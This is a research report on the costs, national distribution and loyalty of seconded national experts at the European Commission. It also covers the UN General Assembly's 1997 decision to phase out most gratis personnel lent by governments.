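These sums use 2026 rates for both years and leave out the cost of travel to and from Brussels, which the Commission also covers. The average includes both junior and senior staff, and a senior specialist would cost more on either route.

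On these figures, the loan saves the public very little overall, but it saves the Commission €186,000, or 57% of the cost of a temporary agent. Irish taxpayers cover most of the difference. The public saves more when the lending government pays lower salaries. If an official costs the home administration €30,000 a year, a two-year loan costs about €200,000 in total, of which the Commission pays 70%. That is much cheaper than a temporary agent, and the flat allowance makes the loan affordable for a government with low salaries.

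The Irish official would receive an allowance of about €5,800 a month from the Commission on top of a salary that the employer must keep at its previous level. The Commission does not treat the allowance as pay, because it is meant for living expenses in Brussels, and normally deducts any similar allowance that the expert gets from elsewhere. An expert with modest housing costs could still be considerably better off than at home, and so have a reason to stay on good terms with both the Commission and the employer when an extension comes up.

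### When the Commission pays nothing

For a "cost-free" SNE, the Commission covers only job-related expenses, such as official trips. These experts come from public administrations or intergovernmental organizations under an agreement or exchange programme, or the head of personnel can approve them individually after considering the department, the work and the geographical balance. They still count in the annual allocation of staff, so a department cannot use them to exceed its staffing plan.

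The European Commission regularly recruits for cost-free posts. Its April 2026 list offered cost-free posts in the agriculture and budget departments, but posts with allowances in the department that enforces its rules for large online platforms (European Commission, 2026). The July notice for the agriculture department also offered a cost-free post, for 24 months in Brussels. Departments may be reserving allowances for skills that are harder to find, though a few vacancies are not enough to establish that.

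The change can be large for the lending government, even though it looks small in the Commission's budget. If Ireland wanted a cost-free expert to receive the same allowances, its two-year bill would rise from €168,000 to about €308,000. For the government whose officials cost €30,000 a year, the bill would more than triple, from €60,000 to €200,000. A government could pay a smaller allowance, but then fewer people could afford to go. Cost-free posts therefore favour rich governments in a way that ordinary SNE posts do not.

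Civil servants who mainly want to learn can join a shorter and cheaper scheme. These national experts in professional training spend three to five months at the European Commission, in groups that usually start in March and October. The Commission tells applicants that it pays only for the cost of official trips.

### How many experts, and from which states

The best recent indication of the total number of SNEs at the Commission comes from the Government of Ireland's *Increased number of Irish officials working in EU Institutions* (March 2026), in which the minister for European affairs counted 51 Irish SNEs there and described them as almost one in twenty of the total. That implies just over 1,000 SNEs, or roughly one for every 32 of the Commission's permanent and contract employees, who number around 33,000 according to the European Commission's *Commission staff*.

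SNEs are much more common in some departments. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Civil service* (2024) found that they made up 10% of staff in the department for migration and home affairs, 11% in financial services and 12% in taxation and customs. The share was 10% at the health emergency authority that the Commission set up after COVID-19, and 19% in its new department for defence industry and space. That department was still advertising for SNEs in April 2026.

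Governments guard their powers closely in several of these areas, and the Commission needs people who know how national administrations work. The auditors accepted that SNEs improve cooperation and fill short-term gaps in expertise, but warned that a very high share of them can put continuity at risk, and that the benefit depends on experts passing on their knowledge before they leave. In a department where almost one person in five is on loan, organizing that handover becomes a routine management task.

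The distribution of SNEs by member state is harder to establish, because the auditors' chart of nationalities covers officials, temporary staff and contract staff, but not SNEs. Ireland is clearly over-represented, with more SNEs per head than any other member state. The Irish government says the country's share of SNEs is nearly three times its share of the EU population. The true ratio is probably closer to four, since Ireland has about 1.2% of the EU's people. It lends more than nine experts per million inhabitants, compared with an average of about two for the rest of the EU.

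Ireland is small and rich, so its lead cannot come from size. Its wealth explains part of the lead, and so does the government's decision to double its spending on secondments. One country is not enough to show that rich states are generally over-represented, and the Irish figures do not show whether large states send more or less than their share. The allowance should make wealth matter less at the Commission than at the IAEA, where the lender usually pays everything. The lender must still do without a specialist for two years or more, which is easier for a large ministry than for a small one with a single expert on the subject.

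The Commission must take geographical and gender balance into account when it plans secondments, and its personnel department must correct any serious imbalance in the Commission as a whole or in any one department. The Commission can turn down candidates because of an imbalance, but it cannot make a government put anyone forward.

The growth of the Irish contingent is also weak evidence about the scheme as a whole, because it reflects one government's plan and other governments may have sent fewer experts over the same years.

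### What the home administration gets back

As at the IAEA, the lender gets back someone who knows how the host works, in this case how the Commission prepares a law and which departments must agree to it. The Irish government describes SNEs as vital for building EU expertise in its own administration, and brings them back to Dublin once a year to share what they have learned. More than 50 SNEs from the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament attended the July 2025 meeting, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Byrne renews call for increased Irish representation in EU institutions* (2025). The timing was useful because Ireland was due to chair the Council's meetings from July 2026 and would need officials who understood the other institutions.

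The Irish government also aims to have Irish people working in the policy areas it considers most important. This does not break the rule on instructions, because a government can choose which vacancies to promote without telling the experts what to do once they are there. But the secondments then reflect the government's priorities as well as the Commission's needs.

The Commission and the governments that send it experts can want different people. The German ministers noted how specialized the vacancies had become and asked for posts for generalists as well, to encourage exchange on coordination and on issues that cut across departments. A generalist who has seen how the Commission settles disputes between departments may be more useful to a state government than a statistician who has spent two years on trade in services. The statistician is usually more useful to the Commission, which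 has plenty of generalists of its own.

The decision does not oblige the employer to use what the expert has learned, and the employer can assign a returning expert to unrelated work. Some lenders do not want all their experts back. Ireland counts its SNEs and other temporary staff as a source of future permanent EU officials. If an SNE wins a permanent post in Brussels, Ireland gains an official there, but the ministry that lent the expert loses the experience it paid for.

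## Where the loyalty of the Commission's seconded experts lies

An official on loan to the European Commission could steer a decision for their government, for example by drafting a proposal to suit their home ministry, or could warn the ministry of plans that other governments have not yet seen. The ministry would not have to order either, because an expert who expects to return has a reason to please it. Researchers call this incentive the "revolving door".

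*Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal 2005) traces the image of seconded officials as national "Trojan horses" to a 1970 book by David Coombes, who thought them highly conscious of their national background. SNEs' ties to their home employer make them a hard test of whether the Commission's staff are independent, and Trondal, Murdoch and Geys call them the "least likely case". If even SNEs put the Commission first, its permanent officials probably do too.

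### The survey of 2011

*On Trojan Horses and Revolving Doors* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) analysed an online survey sent to all 1,098 SNEs who were at the Commission between January and April 2011. About 400 replied, or roughly 36%.

The researchers measured independence with two questions, each asked about the Commission and then about the expert's home country. The experts first said how far they felt, in their daily work, that they represented the Commission, and how far they felt they represented their country's government. They then said how much emphasis they put on the best interests of the Commission, and on those of their home country, when they put forward a proposal. For each question, the researchers subtracted the home-country answer from the Commission answer, so a score above zero means that the expert was more attached to the Commission.

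On both questions the experts leaned towards the Commission, but subtracting one score from the other does not show how strong each attachment is. Someone who gives great weight to both sides gets the same zero as someone who gives little weight to either. An expert who puts the Commission first and the home ministry a close second would count as leaning towards the Commission, even though their loyalty to the ministry might be strong enough for its purposes.

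The researchers then looked for conditions associated with less independence. They found only weak support for the revolving door, so an expert's plan to return home was at best a poor predictor of whose interests the expert served. A better predictor was whether experts thought the Commission treated them like its permanent staff. Those who did acted more in line with the Commission's roles than those who felt set apart.

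A host would find this useful, since it can change how it treats people more easily than who pays them. But the survey recorded everything at one moment, so it may instead be that people who already identify with the Commission are less inclined to notice that it treats them differently. If treatment does affect loyalty, some of the Commission's precautions weaken it, because the limits on what SNEs may do also remind them that they are outsiders.

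Experts from federal states reported weaker attachment to both their country and the Commission. Trondal and colleagues tentatively suggest that some of them were loyal to a region instead, but their data could not confirm this. The questions mentioned the country and its government but not regions, so a Bavarian official who looked after Bavaria's interests could have appeared quite independent.

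The researchers concluded that SNEs are largely integrated into the Commission and act fairly independently of national governments. In a later paper, *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, the same three researchers (Murdoch, Trondal and Geys, 2016) found that experts from countries that prefer national to European powers were more likely to see themselves as representatives of their home government. An expert's independence may therefore depend partly on how far the home country agrees with the organization's purpose.

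### Loyalty to the unit and the profession

Choosing between the Commission and their home government may matter less to most experts than these questions imply. In *An Institutional Perspective on Representation*, Trondal (2006) distinguishes four roles for SNEs. In the national role, they serve their home government. In the supranational role, they serve the Commission or the EU as a whole. In the departmental role, they follow the rules and priorities of a particular unit, and in the expert role, they put professional knowledge first. An SNE can play several of these roles, even on the same day.

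Trondal sent a questionnaire to 125 seconded national experts in 2004, received 72 replies and supplemented them with 22 interviews. Some 84% of respondents felt a fairly or very strong allegiance to their unit and 76% to their profession, compared with 69% to the Commission and 5% to their own government. Only 3% strongly agreed that they put forward proposals they thought best for their country.

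Trondal found that 99% of the experts gave considerable weight to arguments from their own unit, while 14% did so for arguments from their own government, about the same as for those from other countries' governments (15%). Conflicts at the Commission usually arose between departments or between heads of unit and their subordinates, and only rarely between nationalities. Many of the experts wanted to hear more often from their employers at home, who they felt treated them as "out of sight, out of mind".

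Trondal also asked SNEs how their colleagues from other countries behaved, a question that gives them less reason to flatter themselves. Nearly three quarters strongly agreed that these colleagues acted as independent experts. Only 6% strongly agreed that they acted as government representatives, but just 61% strongly disagreed. The remaining third chose a middle answer, which Trondal labels "both/and" in one table and "do not know" in another, so it is unclear whether they thought their colleagues partly represented their governments or could not tell.

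In this survey, senior experts were more likely to see colleagues as government representatives (a standardized effect of 0.60), while those who often met colleagues of other nationalities outside the office were less likely to do so (0.37). Time spent at the Commission made almost no difference (0.07). Each figure is the size of the change in the answer, in standard deviations, when one condition changes by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. These three conditions and two others together accounted for 41% of the variation in the answers.

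These effects are large, but they are based on about 70 people, and the calculation oddly uses the respondents' own rank and habits to explain how they saw other experts. The result for rank may only mean that senior people see more of what governments do.

The sample also favoured a finding of loyalty to the Commission. Of the 69 respondents who gave their country, 57 were Swedish or Norwegian and only one was French. Norway is not an EU member, so its government has no vote on the proposals its experts help to write. Sweden's government admitted that it had no overall strategy for its SNEs. By contrast, one interviewee told Trondal that the French government consulted its experts directly. A Swedish government agency, which Trondal and colleagues cite, reported in 2001 that the British government had an explicit, centrally coordinated policy and used its SNEs to influence the Commission.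 A survey of mostly Swedes and Norwegians could easily miss such efforts.

### What Dutch experts did for their ministries

For *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, Suvarierol and van den Berg surveyed all 62 Dutch SNEs then at the Commission, of whom 46 replied. They also received answers from 44 former experts, most of whom had served between 2001 and 2005, and interviewed 28 people from the two groups.

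The Dutch experts kept in much closer touch with home than the Scandinavians did. Of those in post, 53% used their Dutch network weekly, and the same share sent written information to their home organization every month. Former experts remembered less contact, which suggests either that Dutch ministries had become more attentive or that the former experts' memories had grown more negative over time.

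Suvarierol and van den Berg describe two ways a government can benefit from seconding experts. In signalling, information about plans and objections passes between the Commission and the ministry early on. In frontloading, the government places people where they can shape a proposal before the Commission adopts it. These correspond closely to the two fears that seconded experts will report from inside the Commission and steer its decisions, and the interviews contain examples of both.

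Some experts called themselves an "antenna" for their home organization, and the word "infiltrator" also came up. One former expert said that early notice from a seconded expert allowed officials at home to prepare amendments, alliances or even "sabotage strategies". Another, from the agriculture ministry, worked on plant and animal health rules that restrict trade, and thought it very important for an exporting country to have someone in that position.

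As the experts saw it, none of this was necessarily disloyal. They said the Dutch government gave them no instructions. Several thought their influence came from "thinking as a Dutchman", which meant approaching problems the way they had learned to at home. Such experts can honestly report that they put the Commission first and still draft a text much as the Dutch government would have. The 2011 survey could not detect this because its questions were about whose interests the experts had in mind.

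The Commission also benefits from these contacts. Its officials asked Dutch SNEs whether a proposal would be acceptable in the Netherlands. Several levels of management could change an expert's draft before it became policy. Passing information to a ministry can even be part of the job. Trondal and colleagues quote a former SNE whose head of unit used the expert to leak information to the expert's Dutch organization. Another reported that officials in The Hague had orders to avoid the expert, in case the expert passed on classified information.

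A third former expert sometimes had to assess documents from their own department at home. The expert always read them critically, knowing that this would improve the documents' chances, and believed that this had saved the department from serious mistakes. The Commission may have received better documents as a result, but a government without an expert in that position would not have had the same help.

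One serving expert described the revolving door this way: "The Commission is my boss, but I will go back." The expert was therefore careful about criticizing the Netherlands, but also knew that sounding like a Dutch representative would mean losing authority in the Commission. Both employers could reward or punish the same behaviour, but the Commission was the one observing it during the posting.

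The revolving door may have had so little effect in 2011 because experts gained little from their ministries after a secondment, and so had little reason to do them favours. Only 27 of 43 former Dutch SNEs (63%) were working for the organization that had lent them. More than half (57%) were still at the rank they had held before the posting. The average rise was about half a rank in nearly four years, and 51% thought the secondment had brought them no career advantage.

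The Dutch agriculture ministry behaved differently. Seven of its eight former SNEs still worked there, and some had been promoted to jobs that matched their experience. According to Suvarierol and van den Berg, it also sent officials to strategic positions in the Commission. Nobody has shown that its experts were less independent, and eight people would be too few to settle the question. But the revolving door should have a stronger effect where a government looks after its returning experts, and governments can learn to take more interest in them, as Ireland has. Surveys from 2004 to 2011 may reflect a time when governments paid less attention to the experts they sent.

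### How soon the new loyalty fades

In *The Compound Machinery of Government*, Trondal and colleagues combined the 2004 survey with the two Dutch ones to compare experts still at the Commission with those who had left. The table gives the percentage who felt fairly or very strong loyalty to each body.

| Loyal to | Mostly Nordic experts, in post | Dutch experts, in post | Dutch experts, after leaving |
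|---|---|---|---|
| The unit where they now work | 84 | 98 | 90 |
| The Commission as a whole | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| The EU as a whole | 63 | 63 | 70 |
| Their home ministry | Not given | 73 | 77 |
| The state or administration at home | 9 | 33 | 72 |
| The national government at home | 5 | 13 | 45 |

Loyalty to the Commission was much lower among those who had left, and loyalty to the Dutch state was more than twice as high. The researchers concluded that secondment creates hardly any lasting attachment to the Commission. People mostly become loyal to the place where they work, and their loyalty shifts when they move.

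Loyalty to the EU as a whole lasted, but many experts probably felt it before they arrived. Most of those in the 2004 survey had already favoured European integration, and 52% said that the posting had not changed their view. The comparison is also limited because it involves two different groups of people, and nobody questioned the same experts before, during and after a posting. The researchers reached former experts through personal contacts and could find only 51 of the 91.

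Among serving Dutch experts, 73% felt loyal to their home ministry, 70% to the Commission and 13% to the national government. Trondal and colleagues count loyalty to the ministry as departmental rather than national, which makes sense for a theory about how officials identify with their field of work. But because the ministry employs the experts and is the body most likely to want a favour, their loyalty to it makes them look much less detached than the 13% alone would.

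Loyalty that lasts only as long as the posting is enough for the decisions an expert helps to make in Brussels, but it protects secrets less well. Former SNEs take home what they have learned as they are becoming loyal to a national administration again, and by then the Commission has little power over them.

### How far to trust the answers

All these surveys rely on self-reports. An SNE who admits to serving the home government admits to breaking the rules, so some probably don't report it even in anonymous questionnaires. Trondal and colleagues warn that their data may underreport the national role for this reason. They add that people who apply for a post in Brussels may already have been sympathetic to the Commission.

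The low response rate in 2011 adds to the uncertainty. If 5% of the 400 experts who replied had put their country first, but 20% of the 698 who did not reply had, the total would have been about 160, almost three times the 55 or so expected if the 5% rate applied to everyone. These percentages are invented, but the replies cannot rule them out, and people who take instructions from home have an obvious reason to ignore a questionnaire about it.

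The general pattern, however, does not depend on that one survey. It also appeared among the Scandinavian experts (58% replied) and the serving Dutch experts (74% replied). It held when experts described their colleagues: 94% of the serving Dutch experts thought that SNEs acted as independent experts. If most experts were really working for their governments, many would have had to conceal it to produce all these results. The surveys are much weaker evidence that hardly any experts were doing so.

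Dutch SNEs thought that permanent Commission officials from the Netherlands had less contact with the ministries than SNEs did and were more independent. A revolving door would be expected to produce this difference, but the evidence is again only a perception.

Evidence about behaviour would be more convincing. In *Oil in the Wheels of the Executive Order?*, Fleischer proposes to study the governments that lend experts by counting how many officials they send to each EU institution and policy area over time. If a government's secondments to a department rose shortly before an important law, that would suggest a strategy, though it would not show that the experts carried it out. With access to the Commission's files, researchers could also compare the drafts that SNEs wrote with the positions their governments later took in the Council, and with permanent officials' drafts on the same subjects.

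### Bodies that inspect their members or include rivals

According to the "least likely case" argument, if SNEs are fairly independent, staff with weaker ties to a government should be at least as independent. The argument does not extend to people with stronger ties or under greater pressure, such as an expert whose own government is under inspection.

EU members make many decisions together and share a large body of law and a court that can enforce it. Most proposals that an SNE drafts later go to the Council, where every government can see them and object. An expert who slants a draft or tells a ministry about it too early therefore does limited damage. In an inspectorate, by contrast, a single warning about where inspectors will go next could give a state time to hide what they were looking for.

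Some evidence suggests that independence can survive in more sensitive work. JEPP Online's *The design of autonomy* presents research by Thomas Henökl and Jarle Trondal on the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. Its officials had surprisingly high autonomy from national governments, even though those governments guard their control of foreign policy. Foreign policy is a harder test of independence than agriculture or transport, but the governments involved are still allies and partners.

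The Commission investigates EU member states, for example over subsidies to companies, and some of its SNEs work in the departments concerned. Nine of the 90 Dutch experts worked or had worked in the competition department, and one in the anti-fraud office. Separate results for such a small group would have meant little. The main questions were about roles and proposals and did not cover whether an expert would warn a government about an investigation.

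The surveys show where the average expert's loyalty lies, but a single disloyal expert may be enough to ruin an inspection. Suppose that 98% of lent experts would never pass on a secret and that each decides independently. In a group of 35, the number of cost-free experts in the IAEA's safeguards department in 2022, the chance that at least one would pass on a secret would still be about even. Limiting who can see inspection plans would therefore help an inspectorate more than raising average loyalty by a few points.

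Rivalry between members would probably also lower experts' average loyalty to the organization. Murdoch and colleagues found a stronger national role among experts whose countries were wary of EU powers, even though those countries had all chosen to join the EU. In an organization with hostile members, some governments would oppose its central task. Their experts might still become loyal to their unit and their profession, since managers and daily work influence experts outside Brussels too.

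But a government that wanted information badly enough could deliberately second an intelligence officer, as happened in the UN's inspections in Iraq. The officer's career at home would depend on the secret task, and the officer would know what to answer in a survey.

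## Why the United Nations phased out most of its gratis personnel

While the European Commission continued to borrow national officials, the United Nations General Assembly decided in September 1997 to send home most of the specialists governments had lent to its Secretariat. Delegates objected mainly that only some members could afford to lend specialists, and that those specialists were doing work all members should have paid for. Few delegates accused them of disloyalty.

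### How peacekeeping came to depend on loans

UN peacekeeping grew quickly in the early 1990s. At one point the UN had budgeted for more than 70,000 troops, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 50th meeting* (1997), and its operations cost $3.5 billion in 1994. The Secretariat in New York had to plan, supply and direct these missions, but its own budget was flat. The Secretary-General put the regular budget at $2,608 million for 1994 and 1995 and $2,603 million for 1996 and 1997 in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 51st meeting* (1997). Keeping it flat had required real cuts of $210 million.

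The General Assembly had itself encouraged the Secretary-General, in three resolutions in the first half of the 1990s, to invite governments to provide people free of charge to support peacekeeping from headquarters. Many governments accepted. By February 1997 the peacekeeping department had 134 gratis military personnel but money for only 17 military posts, according to its head, Bernard Miyet, in the United Nations' *Summary record of the 14th meeting* (1998).

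Other parts of the UN borrowed people too. In January 1997 the organization had 443 type II gratis personnel, the category that covers most specialists lent to the UN. Besides the military officers, they included 87 people at the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, 66 experts in humanitarian relief and mine clearance, and 112 people working on the disarmament of Iraq.

According to a November 1996 report by the Secretary-General, which the United Nations (1997) summarized for the press, managers were accepting gratis personnel to make up for shrinking budgets. These personnel had moved from aid projects into research, administration and internal oversight, and increasingly did permanent work alongside regular staff. The Secretariat mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their background or experience, and some of them had signed no agreement with the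 UN.

The Secretary-General told the UN General Assembly that 31 countries had people on loan at the headquarters of the peacekeeping department on 31 March 1997. The United States had 13, France and Italy ten each, and Canada nine. Across the whole Secretariat, excluding the Iraq inspectors, Americans made up 37 of the 334 type II personnel, or 11%. The imbalance was between rich and poor countries, with 80% of gratis personnel coming from developed countries, but no single lender dominated as the United States does at the IAEA.

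According to the same figures, 63 of the 134 gratis personnel in the peacekeeping department at headquarters worked in field administration and logistics, and 37 in the planning division. Only four worked in the office that ran the regional desks, and none held a post at director level. This supports the lending governments' claim that they were supplying military skills. But 24 of the 134 worked in financial management, where the UN's need for people from national governments is less clear.

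### The case against the loans

The Fifth Committee, in which all member states discuss the UN's budget and staffing, held its main debate in March 1997. Tanzania's representative spoke for China and the Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries that then had 132 members. He objected to a system in which a country could take part only if it could afford to keep an officer in New York. He did not question the integrity of the people on loan or the motives of their governments.

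Developing countries had sent thousands of soldiers to peacekeeping missions, and the UN owed them millions of dollars for it. But members of the Group of 77 and China held only 32 of the 125 gratis positions he counted in the peacekeeping department, and one of 63 at the two tribunals. He found it ironic that countries with so many soldiers in the field supposedly had nobody able to plan a military operation. A trust fund existed to pay for officers from poorer countries, but by October 1996 it had brought in only four people.

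Several delegations questioned the independence of gratis personnel. The Secretary-General had reported that most remained employees of their governments, were not covered by Article 100 of the Charter and were not accountable to him, although those who signed an agreement with the UN accepted duties much like those of staff. Pakistan's representative argued that some departments had in effect been "subcontracted to a handful of Member States". Cuba's representative accused some governments of using loaned personnel to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information, but the record of the debate contains no example.

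The Philippines worried about gratis personnel in procurement, where an officer might help choose between suppliers from their own country and others. Egypt objected to their role in internal oversight. These complaints were narrower than Cuba's and easier to act on, because the UN could keep gratis personnel out of particular jobs without proving that anyone had behaved badly.

The argument about money was the most damaging to the governments that lent personnel. The Group of 77 pointed out that some of the countries pressing hardest for cuts to the UN's budget saw little wrong with gratis personnel. The Philippines added that some governments lent people while failing to pay their dues. It named none, but the United States, the largest lender, acknowledged later that year that it was behind on its peacekeeping contributions.

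A government that lends an officer while withholding its dues gains influence over what the UN works on. Dues go into a common fund that the UN can use to hire someone from any country, whereas a loaned officer is one of the government's own people, in a job it has agreed to support. The Secretary-General reported that when the Secretariat asked governments for candidates for vacant staff posts, some said they would rather contribute gratis personnel.

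As a remedy, Conrad Mselle, who chaired the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, proposed that when a government provided people for work already in the budget, the UN should count their value as income and reduce every member's dues accordingly. The government's gift would then benefit the membership as a whole.

The loans also cost the UN money. In 1996 governments were paying about $12.5 million a year in salaries for 124 military officers at headquarters. The UN spent about $2.2 million a year on supporting them, plus travel. With one-off costs such as furniture and computers, its costs came to 33% of the salaries. It asked lenders to pay a 13% charge, but some refused. Japan thought it unfair for all members to share these indirect costs.

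The dispute mostly divided developing from developed countries, but Japan, a rich country that lent the UN a few staff, was also among the critics. It wanted the UN to choose people for approved work from an international pool of applicants. South Korea, which also lent staff, complained about the geographical imbalance and the lack of transparency.

The UN's own staff were also unhappy. Their representative told the committee that the UN was dismissing people for lack of work while accepting large numbers of gratis personnel. Some of these personnel had later become eligible for established posts. She did not doubt their ability, but expected them to be loyal to whoever paid them.

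### The case for keeping them

The United States argued that only serving officers had up-to-date military experience and that the UN could not have hired them in time through its normal procedures. The argument about speed had merit, since the UN's internal auditors later found that recruiting a staff member took an average of 460 days, while a peacekeeping mission may need a plan within weeks.

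The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, replied that the Secretariat had mostly done what the Assembly asked. It said that special circumstances explained nearly all of the largest groups of gratis personnel. The tribunals, for example, were new and slow to recruit, and the prosecutors could not have achieved their early results without investigators and lawyers on loan. The EU opposed limiting the share of gratis personnel in any one unit, because some units could not work without them.

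Turkey disputed the idea that officers' judgement is compromised when their governments pay them. It argued that more than a million soldiers had served in UN peacekeeping while employed by their own governments, that nobody had called them partial, and that there was no reason to treat a few selected officers in New York differently.

The comparison between officers at headquarters and soldiers in the field is weak, because a soldier carries out a plan in view of other contingents and the local population, while an officer at headquarters helps to write the plan, often before other governments have seen it. Turkey also said that the Secretary-General's military adviser sent it a yearly performance report on each of its officers. Turkey meant this to show that the officers answered to the UN, but they were also reminded that their own government would decide what to do with the report.

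Turkey and Singapore had the stronger argument on costs. The UN would have to provide a desk and a telephone for whoever did the work, so it made little sense to charge the lender for them. The EU drew a useful distinction by accepting the charge where a loan added activities that members had not approved, but not where the lent person carried out the UN's existing mandates.

Singapore, itself a developing country in the UN's terms, called the use of gratis personnel a symptom of the financial crisis. It argued that restricting the practice would raise no money and would leave important work undone. It still wanted fairer access for all countries, and it saw no harm in gratis personnel holding senior posts as long as they answered to the UN.

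By the end of the debate, members broadly agreed that the UN could borrow people with rare skills for a short time. Whether members would pay for the other staff was harder to settle. The United States said it could not support the advisory committee's plan to budget for the posts held by gratis personnel, partly because the plan might push spending above the agreed ceiling.

### What resolution 51/243 permits

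The Group of 77 submitted a draft resolution, then withdrew it in favour of a compromise that Marta Peña, a Mexican diplomat, had negotiated. The Assembly adopted the compromise without a vote on 15 September 1997, as resolution 51/243. According to the United Nations (1997), the United States joined the consensus on the understanding that the resolution would not increase the UN's resources or its members' dues. The EU asked for an orderly withdrawal of gratis personnel that would not disrupt the organization's work.

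The resolution leaves type I gratis personnel alone. These are interns, associate experts and technical cooperation experts, for whom the UN already had settled rules. Even the Group of 77 had no objection to them. Everyone else on loan is type II, and the Secretariat can accept them in only two circumstances:

- After the Assembly has approved a budget, they can provide expertise that the UN does not have, for a very specialized function and a limited, specified period.
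- When the UN receives a new or larger mandate, they can give urgent temporary help until the Assembly decides what resources the mandate needs.

The first circumstance covers a lasting gap in skills, and the second covers a delay in funding. In either case, gratis personnel may not replace staff whom the UN should recruit to an authorized post. The peacekeeping department's logistics officers did not fit either circumstance very well, because their work was continuous and the UN could have hired people to do it.

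The resolution also made people on loan subject to the same obligations as staff and told the Secretariat to phase out, "expeditiously", all type II personnel who did not meet the conditions. The Secretary-General had to report to the General Assembly every quarter on the loans he accepted. The Assembly later asked for these reports only every two years, with each person's nationality, length of service and functions. That reduced paperwork, but a loan can now begin and end before member states see it in a report.

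Detailed guidelines followed in 1998. The draft limited urgent loans to six months and barred gratis personnel from supervising UN staff. In the United Nations' *Summary record of the 65th meeting* (1998), the United Kingdom, speaking for the EU, called the six-month limit unrealistic when recruitment took 460 days. It also thought some lent specialists would need to supervise staff. The UN's present manual, under *Restrictions on use*, keeps the ban on supervision, except that lent managers may supervise staff who directly support them.

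### How the Secretariat replaced them

In December 1997 the Secretary-General presented a timetable in the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997). He proposed to let existing agreements run out. The tribunals would replace their lent staff with temporary posts by the end of June 1998, if the Assembly approved the money. Five people in procurement would leave by the end of July. The peacekeeping department would have until the end of 1999.

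The number of type II personnel had already fallen by 130 since March, but the departments contributed very unevenly.

| Where type II personnel worked | 31 March 1997 | 1 November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping department | 151 | 130 |
| Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | 51 | 52 |
| Tribunal for Rwanda | 34 | 7 |
| Humanitarian relief | 71 | 3 |
| Administration and management | 7 | 5 |
| Other offices | 20 | 7 |
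| **Total** | **334** | **204** |

More than half of the reduction was in humanitarian relief, where the UN intended to keep borrowing staff. The Secretary-General explained that the relief office still relied on a significant number of lent staff for technical work, and that they would now count as type I. The totals therefore make the early progress look greater than it was. The Secretariat also moved the Iraq commission's lent staff, whom these figures already left out, from type II to type I. There was a legal reason for that change, since the commission reported to the Security Council under its own rules.

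The peacekeeping department's main obstacle to phasing out lent officers was that it needed funded posts to replace them and time to fill those posts. The officers' agreements were less of an obstacle, because 109 of the 130 in force in November 1997 were due to expire by the end of 1998.

The money would come mainly from the support account, which draws on the budgets of individual peacekeeping missions to pay for their support at headquarters. The Secretary-General asked for 469 posts from July 1998, up from 346 (United Nations, 1998). Of the new posts, 106 would replace gratis personnel. The account's budget would rise by almost $7 million. This assumed that half of the new posts would be vacant over the year, so the full cost would be higher.

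The Assembly approved only 400 posts and told the Secretary-General to cover the lent officers' work within that number, according to the United Nations' *Support account for peacekeeping operations*. The increase of 54 posts was about half the number of lent positions he had wanted to convert. The department therefore had to drop some of the work or give it to people who already had other jobs.

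A review of each post in the department concluded that 36 still needed officers in active military or police service. The UN would now choose and pay these officers. For these posts, the resolution did more to remove the advantage of rich countries that lent staff than to remove the officers' ties to their governments, because the officers still belonged to national forces and could expect to return to them.

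Deadlines moved several times. In April 1998 Miyet announced a plan to end the loans in his department by the end of that year, while the United States warned against a rapid phase-out, according to the United Nations (1998). In June the UN General Assembly set the end of February 1999 as the deadline for recruiting replacements, and in October the Fifth Committee reaffirmed it. The Secretariat had hoped to complete recruitment between September and November 1998, but the United Nations found that the vacancy rate among professional posts in the support account rose from 10.1% in September to 33.6% in November. Part of the increase may reflect new posts that were counted before they were filled.

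### What the peacekeeping department lost

Miyet supported the phase-out in principle but feared it would happen too quickly. In November 1997 he told delegates that gratis personnel made up half of his department's professional staff, which he called altogether unsatisfactory, but that removing them overnight would be "suicidal" (United Nations, 1997). He praised their quality and said that it was too late to build up a headquarters once a crisis had begun. Canada's representative warned that unless members funded the department properly, it would lose the skills it had gained in recent years.

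Three years later the department was short of officers. In March 2000 the Secretary-General asked a panel under Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, to review the UN's peace and security work, as he explained in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General* (2000). According to a summary in StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2000), the panel found only 32 military officers at headquarters for 28,000 troops in the field, and nine police officers for 7,000 civilian police. The panel wanted headquarters expanded quickly.

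That is about one officer for every 850 people in the field. In November 1997, when the UN had about 19,000 soldiers and police on missions, the department had one lent person for roughly every 150. The phase-out cannot explain the whole difference, because the number of peacekeepers had almost doubled and civilians may have taken over some of the logistics and finance work that lent officers used to do. But the comparison supports Canada's warning. Members ended the loans before agreeing to pay for a headquarters of the same size.

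The developing countries' criticism of the loans was still sound. A department that drew half its professionals from governments able to pay for them was unrepresentative, and its staffing was insecure because any of those governments could withdraw its people. The Assembly could have avoided much of the damage by approving the replacement posts first and ending each loan when the new official arrived.

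### Gratis personnel today

Interns now make up most of the UN's gratis personnel. In 2022 and 2023, the UN had 355 type II personnel, fewer than 6% of the total. The table shows how many people of each type served in those years and where they came from.

| Type | Number | From developed countries | Largest nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 5,010 | 48% | China (773) |
| Associate experts | 684 | 79% | Germany (107) |
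| Technical cooperation experts | 116 | 75% | Japan (32) |
| Type II | 355 | 55% | Japan (27) |

The number of type II personnel had almost tripled, from about 120 in the previous two-year period. The Secretary-General attributed this mainly to a need for skills that the UN lacked, such as training people to use heavy equipment and deal with improvised bombs. These tasks fit the first of the two circumstances in resolution 51/243. The earlier figure also covered the pandemic, when the UN had fewer gratis personnel of every kind.

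The 355 is not directly comparable with the 334 of March 1997, because it counts everyone who served at any time in two years, while the 334 counts people on a single day. Specialists on loan are also a much smaller presence in the Secretariat, which had 36,757 staff members at the end of 2023, than they were in peacekeeping in 1997.

Type II personnel now come from 86 countries, up from 45 in 2014 and 2015. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 26, almost as many as Japan, while the United States had only three. Africans made up 22.5%. The personnel come from a much wider range of countries than in the 1990s, although a person's nationality does not necessarily show which government or organization paid. Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia together still provided a third of the type II personnel and technical cooperation experts.

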